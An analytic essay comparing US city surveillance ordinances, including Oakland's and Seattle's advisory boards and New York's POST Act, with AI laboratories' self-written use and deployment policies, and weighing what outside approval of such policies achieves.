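# Self-written use policies and outside approval: the record of city surveillance ordinances and what it suggests for AI laboratories

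## Use policies and who approves them

A use policy is a set of written rules on who may use a technology, what they may do with it, and what happens to the data it produces. Most American police departments write their own use policies for cameras, drones and phone trackers, and don't need anyone outside the department to approve them. But since 2016, more than 20 cities and counties have adopted surveillance ordinances, local laws that forbid an agency to acquire or use surveillance technology until an outside body, usually the elected council, approves the use policy. Companies that develop AI models write similar rules for their models, and people now disagree about how much say outsiders should have in them. One option is to require outside approval, as these cities and counties do.

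Licence plate readers are cameras that record the plate, place and time of passing vehicles. A hypothetical police policy for them lets officers search the records for stolen cars, missing people and suspects in violent crimes, but forbids searches meant to find out who attended a protest. It requires each record to be deleted after 30 days unless a detective has tied it to a case. Neighbouring police forces can run searches if they supply a case number, but immigration authorities get no access. Every one of these terms affects how much the police can learn about residents or who else can use the records. For example, keeping all records for five years instead of 30 days would give the police a searchable history of most residents' driving.

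*An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), a model bill that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drafted for city councils, requires an agency to explain in its use policy why it needs to keep data for as long as it proposes. The agency must also describe how it will find and delete data it collected by accident, what legal standard an outsider must meet to demand data, who will audit the system, and what sanctions follow a breach. The policy is legally enforceable, unlike most internal police guidelines.

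### Four arrangements

The same document can have very different standing depending on who, besides its author, has a say in it:

1. The author alone decides. The organisation writes its policy, and can keep it private or rewrite it next week.
2. The author must publish. A law makes the organisation show its policy to the public, perhaps with a period for comments, but nobody can send the policy back.
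3. An outside body advises. A commission reads the draft and recommends a decision that others are free to ignore.
4. An outside body must approve. Without a yes, the organisation may not use the technology.

"Outside approval" here means a binding decision on a use policy by a body other than its author. Surveillance ordinances provide for it, and several also have an advisory board review the policy before the council votes. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police only to publish their use policies. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, attributes this to quirks in the design of the city's council, which can make the police report their tools but cannot oversee them further.

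AI laboratories have two kinds of document, and both rank lower on the scale. The first is an acceptable-use policy, a company's rules for what customers may do with its models. It might, for instance, ban using them to build weapons. The company writes and interprets the policy, and enforces it, typically by closing accounts. It publishes the terms because customers have to accept them, but it can change them when it likes.

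A deployment policy, often called a frontier safety framework, is a company's rules for when it may release a model or use it internally. It usually sets out which safeguards must be in place first, based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Some legislatures, which once left these policies entirely to the companies, now require companies to publish a policy and follow it. Under these "publish-and-follow" laws, the company still writes the policy and no one approves its content. California enacted such a law for the largest AI developers in 2025.

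Independent review is assessment by a body that neither wrote the policy nor answers to its author. People often confuse it with outside approval, but the term is looser, because the review may be voluntary or mandatory and its result may be advisory or binding. A laboratory that invites outside experts to criticise its framework and then decides for itself has independent review without outside approval.

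Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, starts with the weakness of the courts as an outside check on police surveillance. A judge sees surveillance only after it has happened, and only through the facts of one case. Federal courts took more than ten years to start ruling consistently that police need a warrant for Stingrays, devices that can monitor a phone's location and communications, and by then police forces all over the country had them. Vendors' non-disclosure agreements kept some tools out of court altogether. Fidler wants a body at some institutional distance from the officers it regulates, with power both to set general rules and to make particular decisions, mostly before surveillance takes place. Police departments that regulate themselves lack that distance, however good their rules are.

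The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* reports the opposite objection, that an approval procedure may entrench surveillance by giving it a proper process, whereas critics such as the group Stop LAPD Spying want to abolish the tools. Whether that worry is justified depends largely on how often the approvers refuse.

### Where the ordinances came from

The idea grew out of a dispute in Oakland, California. In 2013 the city and its port were building a Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub fed by cameras and sensors. *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork* (Hofer, 2016) describes plans for more than 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing, with face recognition, licence plate readers and 300 terabytes of storage. This is an opponent's account, since Brian Hofer joined the campaign against the center.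 He later chaired the city's privacy commission.

The Oakland City Council's *Resolution Affirming the Right to Privacy* (2015) recounts that the council gave way on 4 March 2014 and restricted the center to the port and surrounding areas. A City of Oakland staff report quotes a further condition that the center could not start work until an advisory body, with members appointed by each councillor, had developed a privacy and data retention policy. That committee wrote the policy and also recommended a permanent successor, which became a standing adviser on citywide privacy questions, according to the City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission* page. Outsiders wrote the policy in this original case, but under the ordinances that followed, the agency drafts the policy and outsiders judge it.

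The ACLU's lawyers in California were already generalising from cases like this. In November 2014 the ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* offered cities and counties a model law that required agencies to win a vote at a public hearing before going ahead with surveillance technology. Santa Clara County had a law by 2016. In September of that year the national ACLU and 16 other organisations, from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, launched a campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* promised bills in 11 cities, though its list has 12 names, and set out eight principles. One of them ruled out "grandfathering", which means exempting whatever an agency already uses. By April 2021 four of the 12 places had a law of some kind: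 Madison, New York, Palo Alto and Seattle.

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million partnership with General Electric to fit thousands of streetlights with energy-saving LEDs and with sensors, including cameras, for weather, traffic and parking. No councillor formally raised surveillance as a problem, and most residents learned of the cameras from news reports in 2019, according to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*. By that August the police were using the footage to solve cases, and the Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* (2019) reported privacy groups' calls for protections. The case is instructive because elected officials had approved the streetlights as an energy project, with no document in front of them that treated the lamps as a police tool.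 More than 30 organisations formed a coalition over the streetlights, Gizmodo reported, and it backed the ordinance that the city adopted in September 2022.

Fidler counted 14 places with such laws in September 2020, and the Belfer Center counted 16 the following April. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, counted Dayton and Detroit as the 20th and 21st. The ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* page gave 26 in March 2026, and the ACLU of Georgia says the laws cover nearly 18 million people. That total would be hard to reach without New York's roughly eight million, and both Fidler and the Belfer Center include New York in their lists. New York's law does not require real outside approval, so the number of places that require it is a little below 26.

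More cities passed surveillance laws later in 2026, several after residents objected to licence plate readers made by the company Flock. In August, Urbana, Illinois, passed a law requiring council approval of new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. Pflugerville, Texas, had just cancelled a Flock contract when it passed its SAFE Act in October. The act covers AI and data sharing as well as surveillance tools, according to Leh (2026) in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*. In November, the council of Quincy, Massachusetts, gave itself more oversight and required a public hearing before the city signs with a new surveillance company, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026). Anchorage passed an ordinance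 the same month that added reporting and oversight duties for police drones, AI programs and plate readers, according to Hughes (2026) in *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*.

Some of these laws may require only a hearing or a report, not a vote on a use policy, so their terms need checking before they are all counted as requiring approval. *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how* (Steffen, 2026) reports that the city's council adopted a motion in September to create guidelines, but this motion is not yet an ordinance. A reasonable total for the end of 2026 is between 26 and the low thirties, depending on how strict the counting is.

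### The standard procedure

*Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), finds that most of the laws require an impact report and use policies for each new technology, and that almost all require approval by an elected body. The ACLU's model bill and Oakland's law, as set out in the City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), show how these steps fit together.

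The model bill requires an agency to get approval before a purchase, and also before it applies for a grant, accepts a donated or borrowed device, uses an existing tool for a new purpose, or agrees to share data. This prevents police departments from getting federal money and free equipment without a local vote, as they used to.

The agency first writes an impact report, which describes the technology, its purpose, its cost, where the agency will deploy it, how it could harm civil liberties and what the agency will do to prevent that harm. Oakland also requires the report to cover the alternatives that staff considered, the reasons for rejecting each, and the technology's record elsewhere, including failures and abuses. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) on its streetlights describes lamps that record high-definition video around the clock in public areas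 "where no reasonable expectation of privacy exists" and do not use face recognition. The quoted phrase is a legal argument as much as a description, which is to be expected when the agency that wants the cameras writes the report.

The draft use policy accompanies the report. In Oakland, both documents then go to the Privacy Advisory Commission, which can recommend a decision but cannot make one. The commission must recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff may go to the council without one. The ACLU's model bill has no such step. Its community committee gives the council general principles and a yearly assessment of which groups surveillance burdens most, but does not examine each proposal.

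The next step is a public hearing, and the model bill requires the agency to post both documents online for at least 21 days beforehand. An earlier version, the ACLU of Massachusetts' *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, set a longer wait of 45 days between submission and hearing, during which the agency had to hold a community meeting. The council can ask for revisions before it votes.

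Under the model bill, the council may approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal protects people's rights and liberties. It must also find that the agency's use of the tool will not discriminate, single people out for their views, or have a "disparate impact", which means harming some groups more than others. Benefits and costs have no common unit, so a council has to weigh solved burglaries against lost privacy, relying heavily on what the agency has told it. The ban on disparate impact, read literally, is probably the hardest condition to satisfy, because nearly any camera network burdens some neighbourhoods more than others. That may be why none of the 16 jurisdictions in the Belfer Center's survey had copied the model's disparate-impact provisions in full.

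Oakland keeps the first two conditions and replaces the third with a comparison. The council must judge that no alternative with a lower economic cost, or a smaller effect on civil rights or liberties, would work as well. A plate reader could be worth its cost and still fail this test if a less intrusive method recovered as many stolen cars.

After approval, the agency files an annual report on each technology. The report covers how the agency used the tool, with whom it shared data, what complaints and audits revealed, any violations of the policy, and the year's cost. The model bill also requires the council to publish a yearly count of requests received, approved, rejected and sent back for changes. These counts give a refusal rate, which is refusals divided by all final decisions. Proposals that an agency withdraws or amends, or that a council never decides, need separate counts, since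 an agency may drop a plan because it expects the council to reject it.

The council then uses the annual report to check whether the technology still meets the standard. If it doesn't, the council must end its use or require changes to the policy. But neither the model bill nor Oakland's law sets an expiry date for approvals, so renewal depends on the agency filing its report and the council taking it up.

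Technology already in use when the ordinance takes effect also needs approval. Under the model bill, agencies have 120 days to start the process and must stop using the technology if the council has not approved it within 180 days of submission. Oakland's law allows exigent use, meaning emergency use without an approved policy, if staff report it afterwards. Many of the laws also include a private right of action, which lets affected people sue to enforce them.

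### How the main cities differ

In 2021, by the Belfer Center's count, only Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle had an independent review as well as a vote by the elected body. Seattle, whose law dates from 2017, was also the only place to require an equity impact assessment, a study of how a technology affects different groups of residents. Oakland, which adopted its ordinance in 2018, has its commission rank the city's existing tools by their potential effect on civil liberties. Staff must then bring forward at least one policy a month, starting with the highest-ranked tools.

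Berkeley's law of the same year, in the City of Berkeley's *Municipal Code and Zoning Ordinance*, calls the impact report a "Surveillance Acquisition Report" and requires one even for a tool that the city first used in an emergency and now wants to keep. San Francisco combined its 2019 ordinance with limits on face recognition and added its own exemptions.

San Diego consults residents before it consults experts. Under the procedure that the City of San Diego set out for a one-year grace period, staff must hold at least one community meeting about existing technology in every council district where the equipment would be located. The use policy and impact report then go to a Privacy Advisory Board, and the council has the final vote.

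## What agencies write, with and without an approver

Under a surveillance ordinance, the agency that wants a technology writes both the case for it and the rules for its use. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Fox Cahn, 2021) compared 15 local laws on surveillance technology. All of them require use policies and annual reports, and all except New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act also require approval before an agency acquires a tool.

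New York is therefore the natural comparison. Its police publish their policies and take comments but decide the final text themselves, much as AI developers do under California's publish-and-follow law. The POST Act requires the Inspector General for the police department, who works within the city's Department of Investigation, to audit each year whether the police follow their policies. The Inspector General must also recommend changes to the text but can't order them.

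### What a draft must contain

In a city with an approver, the impact report has to give the council reasons to approve the tool. In New York, nobody outside the police decides whether the city should have a tool, so the police don't have to argue that it should. The city merges the impact report and the use policy into a single "impact and use policy". According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the law lists ten subjects for this document, from the tool's capabilities to officer training. The list doesn't include purpose, cost, location or alternatives, which Oakland's reports must cover.

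### Drafts written for an approver

The Seattle police's report on licence plate readers is 353 pages long. It covers when and how often the readers operate, who decides where they go, whether the public can see them and which specific outside bodies can see the data. It also lists research and press articles on the benefits, and the experts the police consulted. New York's policy on the same technology is about ten pages long in the Inspector General's reprint.

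A long report can still be inaccurate. Another of Seattle's plate reader reports is 327 pages long, and a reviewer alleged errors and omissions in the city's reports on the technology. A council member with a few days to read hundreds of pages may also find it harder to notice what is missing.

Berkeley's use policy for body cameras leaves officers wide discretion. A policy can address every subject on the list and still restrict very little, if the rule on each subject is to use good judgement. San Francisco gives its departments an online toolkit that generates a draft, which makes it easier to fill in every heading but probably also encourages stock wording. DeGroff and Fox Cahn found that some places with ordinances submit opaque or boilerplate responses, though they didn't count how often. Critics of a 2023 proposal in San Diego complained of missing information.

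Outside reviewers in these cities can refuse to move a draft forward until it improves. DeGroff and Fox Cahn recount that Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has rejected reports for lack of detail. In February 2020 the commission sent the police department's drone policy to a special committee because members worried about drones over large crowds. The council approved a policy that December, after debates at three commission meetings. It allowed the police to acquire only drones whose capabilities the policy permitted, so they could no longer buy a more capable drone and promise not to use the extra features.

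In October 2020, a council committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked about a batch of police tools. It asked how long the police kept data from ShotSpotter, a system of sensors that detects gunfire, and how many gunshots residents had reported that the system had missed. It also asked which federal agencies had access to two police data systems. Presumably the committee hadn't found clear enough answers in the drafts, so they seem to have had some of the same gaps as New York's. But the committee could ask for the answers before the council voted.

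### Drafts that nobody has to approve

New York's police published 36 draft policies on 11 January 2021, which was the deadline for technology already in use. The public had 45 days to comment. The police received 7,819 comments and classed 7,392 of them as potential spam. The remaining 427 were identical because they came from a form two advocacy groups had put on their websites. Three police lawyers read the comments and decided what to change. The Act didn't require the police to publish any of the comments.

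Some comments led to changes. Critics pointed out that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no standard definition, and the police responded by deleting both from the final policies on face recognition and social media tools. This was lawful, but readers learned less from the final policies than from the drafts.

The Inspector General concluded that the police had "largely complied" with the Act, since every policy had something under each of the ten headings. *Above the Law* (2021), an advocacy group's study of the same policies, concluded that the police had failed to meet even a low standard. The section on outside access could support either conclusion. The police stated there that agencies at every level of government might receive data, as the Act required. But they generally didn't specify which data or what restrictions applied to each recipient, which the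 Act also required.

To measure boilerplate, the Inspector General's staff marked the stock wording in the plate reader policy and counted how many of the 36 policies repeated it almost word for word. The table gives the share of policies that did so for each required subject. The last column shows how the New York City Council later changed the requirement in *Local Law No. 56* (2025).

| Required subject | Policies sharing the stock wording, 2021 | Main change in 2025 |
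|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0% | Maker and product name, with a safety exception |
| Rules for use | 83% | None |
| Security against unauthorised access | 92% | None |
| Retention, access and use of data | 83% | None |
| Public access to data | 94% | None |
| Outside bodies with access | 67% | Name of each body, its data and its restrictions |
| Training | 75% | None |
| Internal audit | 64% | None |
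| Health and safety | 92% | Known hazards, or a statement that a search found none |
| Disparate impact | 86% | Impact of the technology as well as of the policy |

A high figure isn't always a fault, since one state law governs public requests for police records and the sections on public access naturally match. Shared wording on retention is more worrying, because the tools collect very different data. The plate reader policy sets a retention period of five years, but it also reprints a general schedule for case records, under which the police keep some files for one year and others permanently. It doesn't explain when a plate record becomes part of a case file, so a driver can't work out how long the police will keep the record.

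Some of the shared text seems not to have been read carefully. In all 36 policies, the police wrote that their safeguards reduce the risk of "impartial" and biased law enforcement, presumably meaning "partial". In 33 of them, they also wrote that they knew of no health and safety issues with the technology, but they told the Inspector General that they had done no new research on the question.

The section on disparate impact lacked substance in most policies for a different reason. The Act, as the council wrote it in 2020, required the police to assess the impact of the "impact and use policy" on protected groups. The police took this literally and assessed whether the document itself would discriminate. Most of the policies restate the department's commitment to impartial enforcement, and only five discuss whether the technology might affect some groups more than others.

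One of those five is the policy on face recognition. In it, the police acknowledged that some algorithms perform worse on certain racial groups, but cited an unnamed federal study to suggest that human reviewers could correct the errors. The New York City Department of Investigation asked for the study, read it and found that it expressly excluded human review. By then, the claim had been in the published policy for more than a year. An advisory board could have made the same request before the policy took effect.

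The Inspector General's staff also found facts about these tools that the policies omitted. Officers edited photographs of suspects before running them through face recognition software, sometimes in Microsoft Paint. They had no written rules on what they could alter and kept no log of each change, though a badly altered image can lead to a false match. The policy on social media tools is accurate that officers can see only what is public or what a user's privacy settings allow, but it omits that officers created fake accounts and got their targets to accept them. The police kept no history of what investigators did in the social media tool, and they couldn't produce the vendor's terms of use because another city department had arranged the purchase.

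The Inspector General couldn't carry out the audit that the Act requires because the policies were so general that staff had no practical way to test whether officers were following them. None of the complaints the office received in 2021 alleged a breach of a policy, but this is weak evidence of good conduct, since it is very hard for officers to breach a policy that doesn't specify who may receive data.

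### One policy for several tools

The police also put several technologies under one policy. Their policy on "situational awareness cameras", for example, covered Digidog, a robot dog with cameras and microphones, but contained nothing about cameras that can walk. According to Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the police acquired the 70-pound robot in August 2020 and deployed it about half a dozen times, including in a hostage situation and at a public housing building. They gave it up in 2021 after a public outcry that had little to do with the policy.

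The Act requires the police to publish a draft policy 90 days before they first use a new technology. If they treat a new tool as part of an existing group, they can skip both the wait and the public comments. City & State (2023) reported this problem in April. That month, the police announced three tools: new Digidogs, a security robot called K5, and StarChase, which fires GPS trackers onto moving cars. They also introduced a fingerprint app and an augmented reality app that shows police records about the place an officer points a phone at.

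The police wrote no new policy for any of the five tools. They added to existing policies for four and issued nothing for Digidog, which they considered already covered. The Legal Aid Society complained that the new tools needed their own policies and a comment period. The Inspector General agreed only about Digidog (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, 2024). The other four were enhancements or new uses of existing technology, for which the Act allows an addition. But the additions left out required information, such as how long the police keep data from the two apps and what special rules apply to StarChase.

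The police told City & State (2024) that their new tools were merely "enhancements". But when the mayor announced a trial of gun scanners in the subway that year, the police published a new draft policy and opened it for comment. They may have had good reasons to treat a scanner as a new technology and a walking robot as a camera, but the Act gave no one else the power to make that decision in advance.

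### The case for general wording

Secrecy is the most serious reason the police give for being vague. The police regard the name of their social media tool as sensitive, so the Inspector General left it out of the 2022 report at their request. Someone who knows which product the police use can look up what it monitors and move their conversations elsewhere.

They also had practical reasons for grouping tools. They had 180 days to write policies for everything they already used, and argued that many tools work the same way, so separate policies would repeat each other. Fewer policies are also easier for officers to remember. When tools change often, a general policy lets the department replace one camera with another without rewriting the document.

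Critics reply that this wording conceals far more than operations require. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), complained of boilerplate policies "that hide more details than they reveal" in *S.T.O.P. Welcomes OIG Report On NYPD Violations of Surveillance Transparency Law*. The Inspector General's narrower answer seems stronger. None of the 15 recommendations in the 2022 report would make the police publish anything they classify as sensitive. Secrecy may justify withholding a product's name, but it doesn't explain why drivers can't find out how long the police keep plate records.

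The argument that tools change is even weaker, because the Act already let the police add enhancements to a policy without starting again. If officers would struggle to remember a long policy, the department could give them a short manual and publish a longer policy for everyone else.

### The 2025 amendments and the 2026 rewrite

Michael Gerber of the NYPD testified that the police had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times by February 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025). Some of the amendments corrected errors. In April the council passed three bills, summarised in the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025). One lets investigators demand an itemised list of every surveillance technology in use. Another requires a public policy on face recognition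 and biannual audits of its use. The third, which became Local Law 56, rewrote what a use policy must contain.

Local Law 56 restricts grouping by requiring separate policies and the 90-day wait for technologies that "differ in function", such as drones, cameras on autonomous robots and fixed cameras. If the police switch to another maker's product with the same function, they only have to update the existing policy, and routine software patches require no update. This answers most of the objection about changing tools.

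The council also compromised on secrecy. The police must name each technology's maker and product, unless this would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation. If they withhold a name, they must publish an explanation specific to that technology. They can't withhold the name from the Department of Investigation, which may announce that they had no good reason to keep it secret.

The police must now name every outside body with access to their data, and log each time they give data to a private organisation or to the federal immigration and border agencies. The log doesn't have to cover data given to other government agencies, or to a task force for a criminal investigation if the police don't have sole control over the data. The police must also say whether they know of any agency that passes their data on to the immigration authorities.

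The NYPD published rewritten policies on 4 February 2026, as the law's 270-day deadline approached. Its *POST Act* page listed 41 policies that spring. Four were new policies for tools that the police had previously grouped, including StarChase and a category of "tactical" robots that covers Digidog. For 36 of the others, the page gives only a comment period that closed in February 2021, five years before the rewrite. It doesn't show whether the public could comment on the new wording.

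*DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2026) gives the latest status of every recommendation on the POST Act. The figures for acceptance before the rewrite come from reversing the status changes the report lists.

| Review | Recommendations | Accepted before the rewrite | Fully implemented by April 2026 | Still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
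| November 2022, all policies | 15 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| May 2024, five new tools | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| December 2024, drones | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

The police had rejected 11 of the 15 recommendations from 2022, but they accepted eight of those 11 in some form after the council changed the law. They may have begun to soften before that, since they accepted all ten drone recommendations in March 2025. But the council voted three weeks later, so the police may have accepted what they expected to become compulsory. The drone recommendations were also easier to accept, because most of them were to describe the drones more fully.

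The police still reject three recommendations from 2022, all of which would give outsiders more of a role. One would create a working group with council members and community organisations to propose changes to the policies. The other two would have the police hand over the data terms in their vendor contracts. Some of the accepted changes also remain incomplete. The law now requires the police to name every outside body that can see their data, but the Inspector General rates the recommendation to do this as only partially implemented.

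### How far the comparison goes

The two groups differ most clearly on data sharing. Seattle's plate reader report listed specific outside bodies years before New York's law required names. It was also more specific about how and where officers used the readers. The evidence on vendors is more mixed. New York's law now explicitly requires police to name makers and products, while only four of the 15 laws that DeGroff and Fox Cahn compared ban non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Both groups do poorly on retention. The Cambridge committee had to ask for the retention rules, and the 2025 amendments did not change New York's retention requirement.

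This isn't enough to show that an approver makes agencies write better drafts. New York is a single city with an unusually large police force, and its politics may explain some of the difference. The Inspector General looked closely at only three other places. The office chose them for their similar populations, density and security threats, although Santa Clara County is much smaller than New York. Nobody has counted boilerplate in Oakland or Seattle the way the Inspector General's staff did in New York. Seattle also asks for different information, so its report might be just as detailed without a council vote.

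New York's own history is better evidence on that last point. The police had no approver in 2021 and still had none in 2026, yet their policies became more specific once the law required it. They had barely discussed the disparate impact of their tools when the law required them to report only on the impact of the policy, but they addressed it once the requirement covered the technology. So a good part of the vagueness came from a badly drafted law, which a council can fix without giving itself a vote on each tool.

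Fixing the law was slow, however. The Inspector General objected in November 2022 that the Digidog robot had no policy of its own, but the police bought two more and used them under the camera policy. They did not publish a separate policy until February 2026. A council with a vote on use policies could have demanded one before the police deployed the robots.

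## What advisory boards do and how often councils follow them

Few councillors have time to read impact reports as long as Seattle's, so several cities have a board read them first. Southerland studied the boards in Oakland, Seattle, Berkeley and San Francisco in about 2022, and San Diego now also has one. All five can only advise. Southerland wants cities to take surveillance tools away from the police altogether and judges the boards partly by how much they help achieve that, which is a stricter standard than most of the boards' supporters would use.

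### Who sits on the boards

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the at-large councillor and one for the mayor. The mayor appoints the unpaid members to three-year terms, and the council confirms them. Members must have shown an interest in privacy rights, and the bylaws call for a mix of backgrounds that includes a lawyer, an accountant and someone who has worked with surveillance equipment in law enforcement.

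The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has trouble filling its seats. Its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September shows two vacancies, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for the following June lists only five commissioners. Five is the quorum, so a single absence would have stopped the meeting.

Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group has seats for seven unpaid members. The mayor appoints four and the council three, and at least five must represent organisations that serve groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance. Only four seats were filled when Southerland examined the group. Two members worked for nonprofits concerned with civil liberties and racial justice, one was a law student who worked as an investigator at a law firm, and one managed expansion strategy at Amazon.

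Berkeley's police oversight board serves as its advisory board. The mayor and council appoint its nine members, and the city charter lets the board obtain records, issue subpoenas and compel police employees to appear. Oakland's volunteers have no comparable powers to check surveillance claims. Hofer, their former chair, complained that they couldn't verify what the police told them because they had no access to the raw, confidential data.

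Seven of the eight members of San Francisco's board are city officials, including the chief information security officer and a research director from juvenile probation. The board is a subcommittee of the city's technology committee, whose chair appoints the members. Officials probably have more time and technical help than volunteers, but they are reviewing colleagues' proposals, so they lack the institutional distance Fidler had in mind.

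San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board can recommend a technology, ask for changes to the use policy, object, or make no recommendation. It also tells departments how to write better drafts. Its *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) has a sample table that pairs each risk with a safeguard and a test. For example, if the risk is that staff will use a system for unauthorised purposes, the system should require a valid incident number, and an auditor should check that it won't proceed without one.

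None of these boards can block a proposal by failing to act on it. San Diego's board has the same 90-day limit as Oakland's, and Seattle's group has six weeks and can ask for two more. In San Diego, an agency must also stop using an existing technology if the council hasn't approved it within four meetings of first considering it.

### Seattle's plate-reader review

In October 2018, Seattle's police told a public meeting that the license plate readers on their patrol cars recorded 37,000 plates a day, or about 13.5 million a year. A deputy chief conceded the next month that the use policy needed updating, and expected to have a new one by the end of January 2019. The impact report that the working group received on 28 March still didn't include the new policy or show whether the police had adopted one. The group finished its assessment 26 days later, and the police department reprinted it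 in the final report.

The main dispute was over how long the police should keep records of drivers who weren't suspected of anything. The police kept them for 90 days and gave six undated examples of arrests that the license plate readers had helped with. The group pointed out that most of the examples seemed to involve an immediate match with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles, which justifies having the readers but not storing three months of data. It recommended deleting data within 48 hours and keeping nothing on cars that didn't match, though it acknowledged that state law might affect the retention period.

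Southerland reports that the group asked for a 45-day limit on keeping plate data, but the group wrote 48 hours in its own text. A 45-day limit would have been a compromise, whereas 48 hours would have left the police with almost no history to search. Evidence from Oakland later gave some support to the shorter limit. Oakland police kept plate data for two years, but when the city's commission analysed police emails in 2021, it found that officers made most of their searches within 48 hours of collecting the data.

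The Seattle group also recommended that outside agencies sign agreements to follow the same rules as the police, and that the police publish a list of everyone who received data. It asked for regular audits, a log of every access and a count of the crimes the readers solved.

The council approved the readers two years later, in April 2021, and left the 90-day retention period in place. In the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, councillors wrote that they wanted to limit unnecessary retention, and noted that state limits ranged from three minutes in New Hampshire to 30 months in Georgia. They set no limit of their own, but asked the police to report on whether 48-hour retention was feasible and the city's Inspector General to study which neighbourhoods the readers affected most.

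Southerland notes that the final policy allowed access only for specific criminal investigations, as the group had recommended. But the group wrote in its assessment that the existing policy already required a specific investigation, and objected only that the policy didn't define one. So it is hard to name any important point on which the group clearly changed the outcome.

Councillors later revived some of the group's ideas. In June 2024 the council extended the plate readers from 11 police vehicles to the whole fleet of about 360. Councilmember Rivera added an amendment on who could see the data and why, with a record of each person who asked, according to the Seattle City Council's *Council approves expansion of license plate reading technology for police vehicles* (2024). The group had asked for much the same five years earlier. Another councillor, Moore, abstained in committee and planned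 a separate bill for a 48-hour limit on storing the data, KIRO 7 reported. The storage period was still 90 days in the police chief's 2025 memo to the council, published by the City of Seattle. By March 2026 a new state law had restricted the use and storage of plate data, and Seattle was reviewing its programme, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle council debates surveillance, immigration bills ahead of World Cup*.

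The working group had no formal role in the expansion. Seattle's law treats a change to an approved technology as a "material update", which needs a council vote but no new assessment. Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025) shows that the group only received notice of the three updates in 2025. This is a serious gap, because a city can get a small system approved after a full review and then make it 30 times larger without another.

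### What boards change short of refusal

Oakland's commission has had more influence over details. In March 2020 it approved the police policy on live-stream cameras after adding a requirement for written notice whenever officers used them to watch protests or other protected activity. The police could still film protests, but the notice would leave a record. When the commission approved the drone policy that June, it asked the city to pay for the drone only with grant money, in addition to the limit on what the drone could do.

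By contrast, the commission's September 2021 conditions on body cameras were all likely to produce more footage. It asked for instant activation, more training on uploading footage, and a longer buffer, which preserves more of what happened before an officer pressed record. Body cameras record officers as well as residents, and the commission seems to have cared more here about holding the police to account than about collecting less data.

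The commission made its most important discovery in 2020, when it read about a crime analysis tool and found that the tool had a predictive policing function, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. The commission proposed banning predictive policing software and biometric surveillance, and the council banned both in January 2021.

A board can also stop a proposal before it reaches a vote. Oakland planned to give the city's Chamber of Commerce $75,000 for cameras on private property in Chinatown that would share footage with the police. Commissioners objected in March 2020 and later indicated that they couldn't recommend the grant. The city withdrew the proposal and spent the money on street lighting.

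More recent minutes show the commission usually agreeing with the police. At four meetings, in April, May and June 2025 and April 2026, it did not recommend rejecting anything. It sent the difficult items to small committees, which asked for contracts and manuals. The closest vote was on body cameras for officers on a federal task force, which it supported 4–2 with one abstention while noting its concerns. In April 2026 it found a request to change vendors inside an annual report on a police search tool. It recommended striking the request and making any new vendor comply with the existing use policy.

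Berkeley's reviews have become much more thorough. Its earlier police commission approved all four technologies that Southerland examined, with little public comment. In March 2026 the commission's successor, the Police Accountability Board, recommended approving two camera programmes only with changes. The board's *BMC 2.99 Compliance Review* (2026) found that the police had not carried out one of the council's instructions. The council had ordered audits twice a year ("biannual"), but the draft still said every two years ("biennial"). The police had also deleted a ban on linking fixed cameras to plate readers without writing a new impact report on the combined system.

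The board had also read the contract with the vendor, Flock, which the police had given it on 10 March, one day before the date on the board's letter. The city owned its data, but Flock could keep anonymised copies and use them to develop products indefinitely. The contract also capped Flock's liability at about a year's fees. A council could easily miss any of these points, so a board can be useful without a veto if it gets the documents and has someone who can understand them.

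### Advice and outcome

The table covers advice to reject, ban or substantially restrict a technology where the records also show what happened next.

| City and year of advice | Technology | Board's advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2019 | Police plate readers | Keep data for 48 hours at most | Council approved them in 2021 and left the 90 days in place |
| Oakland, 2020 | Predictive policing and biometric surveillance | Ban both | Council banned both in 2021 |
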